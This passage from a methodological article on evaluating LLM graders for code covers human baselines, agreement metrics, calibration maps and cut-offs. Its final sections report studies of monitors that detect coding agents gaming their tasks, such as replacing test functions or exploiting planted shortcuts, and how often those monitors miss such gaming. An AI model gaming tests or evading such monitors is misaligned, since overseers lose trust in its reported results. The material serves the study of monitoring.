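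Rejected patches also include both those that fail to fix the bug and those that only break the project's style rules. In real projects, developers often revise a patch after a request for changes, but the models had no chance to do so. A grader that gives a rejected patch 4 out of 5 is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Why a pooled label is an easier target

Many studies compare how well a grader agrees with a pooled label (the mean or median of several experts' ratings) with how well the experts agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, the November 2026 reanalysis by He and colleagues, discusses a study that did this for commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe a change. GPT-4's correlation with the average of six raters was close to the correlation between pairs of raters, and the original researchers took this as a sign of comparable performance.

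This comparison favors the grader, for reasons that are easy to see if each rating consists of a view that the experts share plus some personal noise:

1. When one expert is compared with another, both scores contain noise, and both lots of noise lower the agreement.
2. Averaging several experts' scores cancels much of their noise, because some are too high where others are too low.
3. When a grader is compared with that average, most of the noise is on the grader's side only. The grader gets a higher figure than the experts do, even if its own scores are exactly as noisy as theirs.

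The size of the advantage follows from R, the correlation between two experts. The reliability of the average of K experts is given by the Spearman–Brown formula, and an additional rater who is as noisy as the others should have the following correlation with that average:

R_K = K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R)

expected correlation = √(R × R_K)

With six experts and R = 0.5, R₆ is 3/3.5 = 0.86, and the comparisons come out as follows:

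| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.50 |
| A grader as noisy as an expert, with the average of all six | 0.65 |
| One expert with the average of the other five | 0.65 |
| A perfect grader with the average of all six | 0.93 |

Reporting only the first two rows would make the grader appear to beat the experts, when it is no better than any of them. The third row is the fair comparison. The last row gives the most any grader can be expected to reach, because even the average of six experts contains some noise. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling for data in which some items have more ratings than others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both kinds of reference, one for a typical rater and one for an ideal model.

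### The matched human baseline

The matched human baseline is the agreement of a held-out expert with the pooled ratings of the other experts. He and colleagues hold out every rater in turn. With hᵢⱼ for rater j's score on item i, and mᵢ₍₋ⱼ₎ for the median of the other raters' scores on that item, they compute one ordinal Krippendorff's alpha over all the resulting pairs:

α_ref = α over all pairs (mᵢ₍₋ⱼ₎, hᵢⱼ)

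matched gap = α_ref − α_grader

Here α_grader is the alpha between the grader's scores and the median of all the raters' scores. A positive gap means the humans have the higher alpha.

Suppose four experts give a patch 2, 4, 5 and 5. Holding out the 2 leaves a median of 5, so the pair is (5, 2). Holding out the 4 gives (5, 4), and holding out either 5 gives (4, 5), so the patch contributes four pairs. The grader and the experts aren't tested in exactly the same way, because the grader is compared with the median of four scores and each expert with the median of three. With only three experts, the median of the remaining two is their average, which removes little noise.

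Another way to avoid the problem is to skip pooling and treat the grader as an extra rater. He et al. also do this, comparing the grader's average agreement with individual humans to the average agreement between two humans. The resulting gaps were within 0.07 of the matched gaps on all nine of their comparisons.

Two formal tests compare a model with human raters to decide whether it can replace one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) holds out each person in turn and counts how often the model is at least as close to the remaining raters as that person is. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, with a small allowance for being cheaper. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human rating per item with the model's and checks whether the panel's agreement falls by more than a small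 margin. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed this test in 71 of 201 cases, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

### Nine comparisons on software tasks

He and colleagues applied the matched baseline to three sets of human ratings. Three raters scored each code summary from Crupi and colleagues, six scored each of 400 commit messages, and nine computer science students rated the readability of each of 124 Java snippets. The commit message raters gave one score for how well each message described what had changed and another for how well it described why.

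He and colleagues sorted the items by how well the raters agreed:

| | High agreement | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries (three criteria, two languages) | 30–64% | 33–60% | 3–12% |
| Commit messages, what changed | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Commit messages, why | 21.2% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Readability | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because "high" agreement is defined differently across them. In the first three rows it means that all three or all six raters gave the same score, but for readability it means that at least five of nine raters gave the median score. Even so, at least a third of the items on every criterion fell short of high agreement.

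The next table gives alphas over all items. "Original" is the best grader from the study that first published the ratings, which is GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The multi-agent graders CodeVisionary and SWE-Judge (which He and colleagues call SE-Jury) ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

| | Human with human | Matched baseline | Original | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SWE-Judge |
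|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
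| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit message, what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit message, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The choice of baseline changes the conclusion in two rows. On readability, Mistral Large seems to beat the students, with 0.28 against 0.23, but a held-out student reaches 0.40 against the average of the other eight. The formula for an equally noisy rater also gives 0.40 when R is 0.23 and eight people are averaged, so averaging out noise seems enough to explain the change. On the reasons for a commit, GPT-4 goes from 0.05 ahead (calculated before rounding) to 0.03 behind. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, but the original graders were significantly below the matched baseline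 in the other seven rows.

The three newer models were significantly below the baseline in all 27 of their comparisons. Four of the multi-agent results were not significantly different from the baseline: CodeVisionary's on conciseness in both languages and on readability, and SWE-Judge's on readability. But CodeVisionary had an alpha of only 0.02 for the fluency of Java summaries, and SWE-Judge was worse than chance on conciseness. Both may have matched the baseline on readability because a score combined from several assessments resembles a pooled human label, but the experiment doesn't test this.

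### Why graders seem to win on contested items

For 91 of the summaries, the three raters each gave a different content score. On these, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was close to zero. The model appears far better than people at judging difficult summaries.

But the summaries were selected for this group because their raters disagreed, so the humans' agreement had to be low. The grader's scores played no part in the selection. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows with simulated data that even random labels can benefit from this kind of selection. If two people disagree about an item, their agreement on it is zero. A third label, even a random one, matches one of them or neither, so its agreement with them can't be lower than their agreement with each other.

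He and colleagues tested for this effect by putting a human in the grader's place. They held out one of the three raters, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out person as if that person were the grader. The results on contested summaries were:

| Judge | Matched gap, Java | Matched gap, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | −0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, same summaries and same two raters | −0.26 | −0.30 |

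Negative gaps favor the judge, so an ordinary human rater also "beats" the humans on contested summaries, and by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo does. The model's lead is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

Because the commit messages had six raters, He and colleagues could also use three raters to find the contested messages and the other three to measure agreement. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On contested messages about the reasons for a change, GPT-4's lead was 0.03 with separate groups, compared with 0.24 in the usual comparison and 0.06 against the matched baseline.

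Selecting only the messages that all six raters scored the same also biases the comparison against the grader, because human agreement is then perfect by definition and any grader must look worse. He and colleagues corrected for this by holding out one rater and counting a message as unanimous when the other five agreed. The held-out human's alpha then fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for ratings of what had changed and to 0.76 for ratings of why. GPT-4 was still significantly below both. The newer models had very low alphas on the unanimous "why" ratings, from −0.03 to 0.30, but these scores were also heavily skewed, which depresses chance-corrected statistics, as an earlier section explained.

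### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for each level of agreement are hard to turn into a ranking of graders. He and colleagues therefore propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), in which 0 means no closer to the experts than random scoring and 1 means as close as the experts are to one another. It uses three distances for each item:

- C is the average distance between two experts' scores.
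- D is the average distance between the grader's score and an expert's.
- U is the expected distance between an expert's score and a random one, drawn according to how often the experts use each level across the whole benchmark.

Each item gets a weight w, which is larger the more closely the experts agree compared with random scoring:

w = U − C, or 0 if C is larger than U

HCA = sum of w × (U − D) / sum of w × (U − C)

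Take three patches from a benchmark in which the experts use the levels from 1 to 5 equally often:

| Patch | Experts | Grader | C | D | U | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Y | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Z | 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.80 | 0 |

For patch X, a random score is 3, 2, 1, 0 or 1 levels from the experts' 4, which averages 1.40. Patch Z drops out because its experts are further from one another than from random scores. The result is:

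HCA = (1.40 × 0.40 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (1.40 × 1.40 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 1.23 / 2.40 = 0.51

The grader's agreement with the experts is about halfway between the level expected from random scoring and the experts' agreement with one another. If it had given patch X a 4, its HCA would have been 1.09. That exceeds the human level of 1 only because its score of 2 for patch Y is closer to the three experts' scores, on average, than those scores are to one another. A grader can therefore score above 1 by choosing the middle of the experts' scores, even if it knows nothing about the code that they don't.

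On the commit messages, contested "why" ratings make up half of the items but only 17% of the weight. QwQ-32B, an open model, had the highest HCA on the "why" ratings, at 0.91, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on the ratings of what had changed, at 0.79. On the conciseness of Java summaries, all three newer models had an HCA below zero, from −0.32 to −0.42, so a random scorer would have been closer to the raters.

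On readability, CodeVisionary's HCA was 1.13. But the students disagreed so much that random scores were almost as close to theirs as theirs were to one another, and even the small model Mistral 7B reached 0.61. He et al. warn against ranking graders on such data.

HCA also has weaknesses. It measures distances in levels, so it assumes the steps of an ordinal scale are equal. It may also be slightly unfair to graders, because when experts agree on an item by luck, that item gets more weight and the human reference looks better than it should.

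### Mistakes and defensible differences

How a team should handle disagreement depends on its cause. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish disagreement caused by lapses of attention, by real differences in interpretation, and by making people choose one answer when they find several reasonable. For example, the function `sum_up_to` from the first section returns 10 instead of 15, so a reviewer who calls it correct has made a mistake, and averaging that verdict with the others only hides the mistake. But if reviewers rate the function's usefulness from 1 to 5, a 2, a 3 and a 4 are all defensible.

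Asking the same person to score the same code again helps to separate noise from differences between graders. In the Java study, grades changed by one to two steps when the same person regraded the code. Differences between people can't explain those changes, so at least that much of the disagreement was probably noise. More raters, or a discussion of the doubtful cases, would reduce that noise.

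A clearer rubric can reduce differences in interpretation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people and 13 language models classify political texts from 14 published studies. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among the people and between people and models. The models also disagreed most about the texts on which the people disagreed, which suggests that models could help find unclear rules before experts spend time on them. The same should hold for code. A rule about how much to deduct for an unnecessary window would probably have brought the grades D and A+ closer together.

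Experts will still disagree sometimes, even with a good rubric. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. If the experts consider both a 3 and a 4 reasonable, a grader that gives a 3 then counts as right. In their test on toxic comments, the usual comparison with a single label selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several answers.

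High agreement among raters also doesn't guarantee that they are judging the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of two human panels. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did, and the crowd's ratings hardly distinguished between the 16 systems that had written the summaries.

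The model would have looked useless against a matched baseline computed from the crowdworkers and fairly good against one computed from the experts. Students, maintainers and security reviewers may differ just as much about code, so a code grader should be tested against the people whose judgment it is meant to replace. Publishing each person's ratings lets others check how much the raters agreed.

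## Correcting scores and choosing a cut-off

A developer who has scores from the right experts can bring a grader closer to those scores by changing the prompt, collecting more scores for each item, converting the grader's scores afterwards, or moving the cut-off without changing the scores. Converting scores can remove a severity shift and widen a compressed range, but putting the items in a better order takes new information about the code.

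### Defining the levels and adding graded examples

The easiest remedy is to add a written description of each score level to the prompt, perhaps with a few programs that experts have already graded.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested five ways of prompting language-model graders on essays, biology answers, attempts to make chatbots misbehave, and DNA-ordering tasks, but not on code. The simplest method was a single prompt with the whole rubric and a description of every score. Its average error, as a percentage of the scale, was 9 to 25 points lower than that of the baseline graders. But the baseline graders were weaker models given the same kind of rubric, so this gain comes from the model and doesn't show what the descriptions contribute.

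In the comparison of prompting methods, results were generally worse when a model rewrote the rubric, when a program split it into weighted subcriteria, and when software optimized the prompt using graded examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimized prompts fitted the examples too closely. Language models had written and scored those examples, so examples graded by experts might still help.

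The evidence on code is also mixed. Asgari and colleagues found that specific checks brought the pass rates of three Claude models closer together, but Crupi and colleagues found that giving GPT-4-turbo the human raters' instructions lowered its agreement with those raters. A developer should therefore compare the old and new prompts on expert-graded code that appears in neither prompt.

### Averaging repeated scores

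Averaging needs several scores for the same item, from one grader or several. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much one grader's scores vary when it rates the same response repeatedly. Twelve models rated responses to 5,000 general chat prompts ten times each, with random sampling on. The most consistent models gave their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

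If the random part of a grader's score has a standard deviation of s, the average of n runs has a random error of:

s / √n

With s = 0.6 levels, averaging four runs reduces the error to 0.3 levels, and averaging nine reduces it to 0.2. Averaging can also break ties between patches, as it probably did between solutions in the mathematics study by Son and colleagues.

If a grader is consistently one level too lenient, averaging a hundred runs will not correct the error. This may be why averaging 20 scores helped so little in the experiments on code by Wang, Guo and colleagues.

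Averaging different graders can also cancel mistakes that they don't share. If the graders' errors have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of c with one another, the error variance of the average is:

s² × (c + (1 − c) / n)

With c = 0.5, even an unlimited number of graders would only halve the variance. Weak members can also make a panel worse than its best grader. On one set of summaries in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a fixed panel had a Kendall's τ of 0.64 with human ratings of faithfulness to the source, while two single models each reached 0.69.

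### Using the probabilities behind the score

Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The expected score uses the probabilities of all the levels instead of only the level that the model prints. With p(k) for the probability of level k on a scale from 1 to K:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + K × p(K)

Suppose a grader prints a score of 4 for two patches because 4 is the most likely score for each, with a probability of 0.6. For patch A, the remaining probability is 0.3 on level 5 and 0.1 on level 3, so the expected score is 4.2. For patch B, it is 0.1 on level 5 and 0.3 on level 3, so the expected score is 3.8, which ranks patch B below patch A despite the tie in printed scores.

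Ties were very common in the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues. Each chat prompt came with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred, and the graders scored each response separately. The published agreement rates, with and without credit for ties, imply these results:

| Grader and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
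| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A longer scale broke many ties, but this did not always improve the ordering. For Llama, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 11.1 percentage points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 4.3. For InternLM, the two shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, so the extra levels separated tied pairs no better than chance.

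Expected scores did better for some models. The next table shows the average share of pairs in the right order on ten benchmarks, with printed ties broken at random, and the average correlation with ratings of single responses:

| Grader | Pairs, printed 1–10 score | Pairs, expected score | Correlation, printed | Correlation, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
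| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 0.36 | n/a |

Girrbach and colleagues report that the method improves choices between two responses by up to 5 percentage points, although the published averages for Phi-4 imply nearly 6. Correlations with ratings of single responses hardly changed, so the method is more promising for picking the best of several patches than for matching experts' scores.

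Prometheus failed completely because it did not follow the instruction to print only a rating. Qwen3 14B followed the instruction, but the probabilities it gave to the ratings did not reflect quality well. Asking it whether a response was good recovered the lost information, and its probability of "yes" ordered 78% of pairs correctly. However, these yes/no probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and they correlated less well with ratings than expected scores did for every model that could use both methods except Qwen3 14B.

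The expected score also requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The score is repeatable for a fixed input, but not necessarily accurate. Girrbach and colleagues write that stretching and shifting such scores effectively solves the calibration problem, but finding the right stretch and shift still requires expert scores.

### Fitting a map to expert scores

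A map converts each grader score to an estimate of the expert score. To fit one, the developer needs a sample of items that both the grader and the experts have scored. With g for the grader's score and e for the experts', these are four common types:

| Map | Formula | What scores of 3, 4 and 5 become for the ten patches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + b × g, with b = covariance / grader's variance | 0.9, 2.7, 4.5 |
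| Isotonic | The never-decreasing function m with the smallest sum of (e − m(g))² | 1.0, 2.6, 4.5 |
| Quantile matching | The lowest expert level whose cumulative share is at least that of g | 1, 3, 5 |
| Ordered logit | P(e ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_k − b × g))) for each level k | No finite solution |

The linear map raises the corrected score by the same amount for each extra point from the grader. The isotonic map allows these steps to differ, as long as the corrected score never falls when the grader's score rises. For the ten patches, the isotonic map replaces each grader score with the experts' average for the patches that received it. For example, a 4 becomes 2.6, because the experts' scores for the five patches with a 4 average 2.6.

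Quantile matching uses the histograms of the grader's and the experts' scores to replace each grader score with the expert score at the same percentile. The grader gives 60% of the patches a 4 or less, and the experts give 60% a 3 or less, so a grader score of 4 becomes 3.

An ordered logit estimates the probability of each expert level, which is useful for a decision such as "merge if the chance of a 4 or 5 is at least 90%". It estimates one slope b and a boundary t_k between each pair of neighboring levels. The model has no finite solution for the ten patches because the grader's scores separate some expert levels perfectly, so a steeper slope always improves the fit. This problem is common in small samples.

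Rounding the linear map to whole levels turns 3 into 1, 4 into 3 and 5 into 4:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After the map | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Exact agreement rises from 20% to 60%, the mean absolute error falls from 1.1 to 0.4, and quadratic weighted kappa rises from 0.47 to 0.83. The severity shift disappears. Four one-level errors remain, on patches 2, 3, 9 and 10.

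No other map can match the experts on more than six patches. The grader gave a 4 to two patches that the experts rate 2 and three that they rate 3. Any map has to give all five the same new score, so at most three can match. At most two of the four patches with a 5 can match, and patch 1 brings the maximum to six. The rank correlations stay the same because the map doesn't change the order of the scores.

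These results are too favorable because the developer used the same ten patches to fit the map and to test it. If the developer fits the line ten times, each time leaving out the patch it will then score, the number of matching patches drops from six to four.

### How well maps work on new items

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 correction methods on items that had played no part in the fitting. GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models scored chat answers, summaries and dialogues on five-point scales. None of the five datasets was about code. These are median results, with the uncorrected values worked out from the published improvements:

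| | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.77 | 0.37 | 42% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

All three maps reduced the typical error by at least a quarter. Quantile matching clearly reproduced the experts' histogram best, as it is designed to do. The comparison may slightly favor quantile matching and the linear map, because Subasic and colleagues fitted both step by step and appear to report the best step, while they fitted the isotonic map only once. The median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction.

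The isotonic map moved the histogram slightly further from the experts' because it replaces each score with an average, and averages lie closer to the middle than the scores that go into them. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), isotonic maps removed the average gap between strict graders' scores and an expert panel's. But they also raised all the scores toward the maximum of 5, which brought the scores for good and very good diagnoses closer together.

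Quantile matching has a different weakness, because it ignores how grader and expert scores are paired. The grader without discrimination in the first section had exactly the same histogram as the experts, so quantile matching would leave its useless scores unchanged. A linear map would have a slope of zero and give every program a 3, which at least makes the problem obvious.

A few hundred expert scores are usually enough. For methods that used the whole fitting sample at once, a tenfold larger sample reduced error by only 4.3% on average. For methods that learn one item at a time, median error was about 9% above the same run's lowest error when stopping after 100 items, and 5–6% above it when stopping after 200.

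No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark in which every item has its own rubric, and more data did not help. Code graders that use a new checklist for each task may have the same problem.

A map can separate tied items if it uses another input besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds response length, because LLM graders often prefer long answers regardless of quality, and reports that this improved the ranking. For code, the extra input could be the size of the diff or the result of a static check.

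### Choosing a pass mark

A pass/fail decision doesn't need a map, because moving the cut-off has the same effect. Suppose the experts would pass any of the ten patches that they rate 4 or higher, which means patches 7 to 10:

| Grader's cut-off | Patches passed | Good patches passed | Bad patches passed | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 40% | 0 |
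| 4 | 9 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 1 |

The grader is lenient, so applying the experts' cut-off to its scores gives poor results. A cut-off of 5 reproduces every expert decision, although the grader's scores match the experts' on only two patches. Wang and colleagues, whose graders were too severe, advise against using raw scores as a gate, and an untested cut-off of 4 illustrates the risk of doing so.

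A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives the grader catches (the sensitivity) against the share of negatives it wrongly includes (the false-positive rate) at every possible cut-off. Here a positive is a patch the experts would pass. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering, as in this example.

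Ties limit the choice of cut-offs. If the experts passed only patches that they rate 5, the grader would have no suitable cut-off, because it gives patches 7 to 10 the same score. A cut-off of 5 would pass two good patches and two that the experts reject, and a higher cut-off would pass nothing. The AUC would be 0.875.

The choice of cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A team can estimate the harm from false positives and from missed cases, then pick the cut-off with the lowest total. Or it can limit the false-positive rate to, say, 5% and choose the cut-off that catches the most real cases within that limit. Checking that the limit holds takes many negative examples. If a grader flags 5 of 100 honest runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

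### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to know which patches are good, only what share of them is. The observed pass rate includes good patches that the grader passes and bad patches that it passes by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

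true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for LLM graders, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from an expert-labeled sample. For the ten patches and a cut-off of 4, sensitivity is 1, specificity is 1/6 and the observed pass rate is 0.9. The formula gives (0.9 + 0.167 − 1) / 0.167 = 0.4, which is the experts' pass rate. The two must match in this example because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same ten patches.

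The denominator shows how far to trust the correction. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad patches equally often, in which case no correction is possible. When it is 1/6, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of six points in the corrected rate. If the same grader passed 80% of a new batch, the estimated true pass rate would be −20%, which is impossible.

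The small gaming detector from Kezendirane's study, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 43%, shows the problem on a more realistic scale. If it flagged 60% of a new batch of runs, the corrected estimate of runs that gamed their task would be 8%. But the specificity was measured on only 35 honest failures and could plausibly lie between 28% and 59%. Across that range, the corrected estimate goes from zero to about 37%.

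Correcting two models' pass rates with the same sensitivity and specificity can be worse than not correcting them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a small denominator in the correction can greatly amplify the bias. Suppose agents A and B both produce good patches 40% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 80% for A but 70% for B, whose faulty code looks more convincing. The observed pass rates are 48% and 54%. Correcting both with A's figures gives 40% and 48.6%, so B's false lead grows from 6 points to nearly 9. Each agent therefore needs its own expert-labeled sample to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity on its patches.

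### Cut-offs for suspicion scores

Graders that look for test-gaming need a cut-off for the same reasons, and a 5 from one may be as suspicious as a 1 from another. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured this in an appendix to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their graders scored 1,577 answers to programming problems, and some of those answers replaced the function meant to test the code. Each grader gave a whole number from 0 (a genuine attempt at the task) to 10 (an answer devoted entirely to manipulating the evaluation), with anchors at five points.

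The aim was to flag at most 5% of the honest answers, which required a different cut-off for each grader:

| Grader | Cut-off | AUC | Gamed answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0.909 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 0.820 | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 0.838 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 0.884 | 84.2% | 11.1% |

For Kimi, any score above 0 counted as gaming. No cut-off met the 5% target for DeepSeek, because it gave 11.1% of the honest answers the maximum score of 10. Its AUC was still the second highest of the four. A good AUC therefore doesn't guarantee a usable cut-off, especially when a grader's scores bunch at the end of the scale where the cut-off has to go.

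The cut-off also changed with the task. For Qwen3 235B, the cut-off was 3 on code and 7 on medical advice, where the grader had to detect answers that flattered the patient's theory. At a cut-off of 7, the grader caught only 14.1% of these answers. On biographies padded with invented facts, even a cut-off of 10 flagged 25.4% of the honest answers, though that test had only 93 biographies.

Wong and colleagues chose the prompts and cut-offs on the same answers they used to measure the results, so the graders may do slightly worse on new answers. If 1% of answers were gamed, only about 16% of Kimi's flags would be correct.

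### Categories, verdicts and confidence

Other gaming graders return a category or a yes/no verdict, often with a confidence value. The cut-off is then partly implicit in the definitions and in how much evidence the model treats as sufficient.

In EvilGenie, the grader classifies a solution as gaming, heuristic or legitimate. It answers two yes/no questions, one about gaming and one about heuristics, and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as gaming and 25.3% as either gaming or heuristic. The choice of which categories to count can therefore change the reported rate more than fivefold, even when the grader's judgments stay the same. Reporting all three categories lets readers make that choice themselves.

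With human review as the reference, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 gamed solutions and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. The reviewers mostly looked at solutions that some detector had already flagged, so there may be gamed solutions that every detector missed, in which case GPT-5's true sensitivity would be lower.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked graders for a yes/no verdict, the type of gaming and a confidence value. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 long coding conversations that Claude wrote and engineers checked, of which 249 contain no gaming. The best grader, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when given one conversation at a time and 63% when given several together.

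That detection rate is the macro F1 from the section on categories, although the paper sometimes misdescribes it as the share of gaming found. Coin flips would score about 50% on the full set, so GPT-5.2's 45% is very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed most of the gaming, which suggests its internal cut-off was too strict. A lower cut-off on the confidence values might have caught more, but Deshpande and colleagues report results only for the yes/no verdicts.

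A drawback of grading several conversations together is that the result for each one depends on the others in the batch. The graders identified the type of gaming better when 90% of the batch was honest than when 25% was. Their verdicts were fairly repeatable, with an average kappa of 0.795 between runs of the same model, but this did not show that they were accurate.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then classified each run as gaming, not gaming or unclear, and added a probability. The two graders had different internal cut-offs, but they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

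In one kind of task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could be expected to get more than 50% right. On these 420 runs, the graders agreed 86.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. Prasad and colleagues explain that the two graders applied different noise thresholds. The smallest version of the task had 20 test rows, and a random guesser gets at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time. One grader may attribute such a result to luck and another to gaming.

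The published counts support this explanation. Both graders flagged 41 of these runs, GPT-5.4 alone flagged another 47, and Claude alone flagged 8. If the disagreements were mostly random, the last two numbers would be closer. Because GPT-5.4 flagged 88 runs and Claude 49, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.67 even if GPT-5.4 had flagged every run that Claude did. A written rule about how far above 50% a score has to be for a run to be flagged would probably help more than a better model. The probabilities could also have been used to test whether separate cut-offs would increase agreement between the graders, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

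Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right. Prasad and colleagues also collected human labels for a small sample of mostly difficult runs. Each grader matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs, and the two graders matched it on 18 of the 23 runs where they agreed with each other.

### When to fit again

A map, a cut-off and a pair of error rates all describe one grader using one prompt on one kind of code. They can become wrong if the grader, the prompt or the kind of code changes. Even a newer model from the same company can grade more harshly or more leniently, as in Sunkavalli's essay study.

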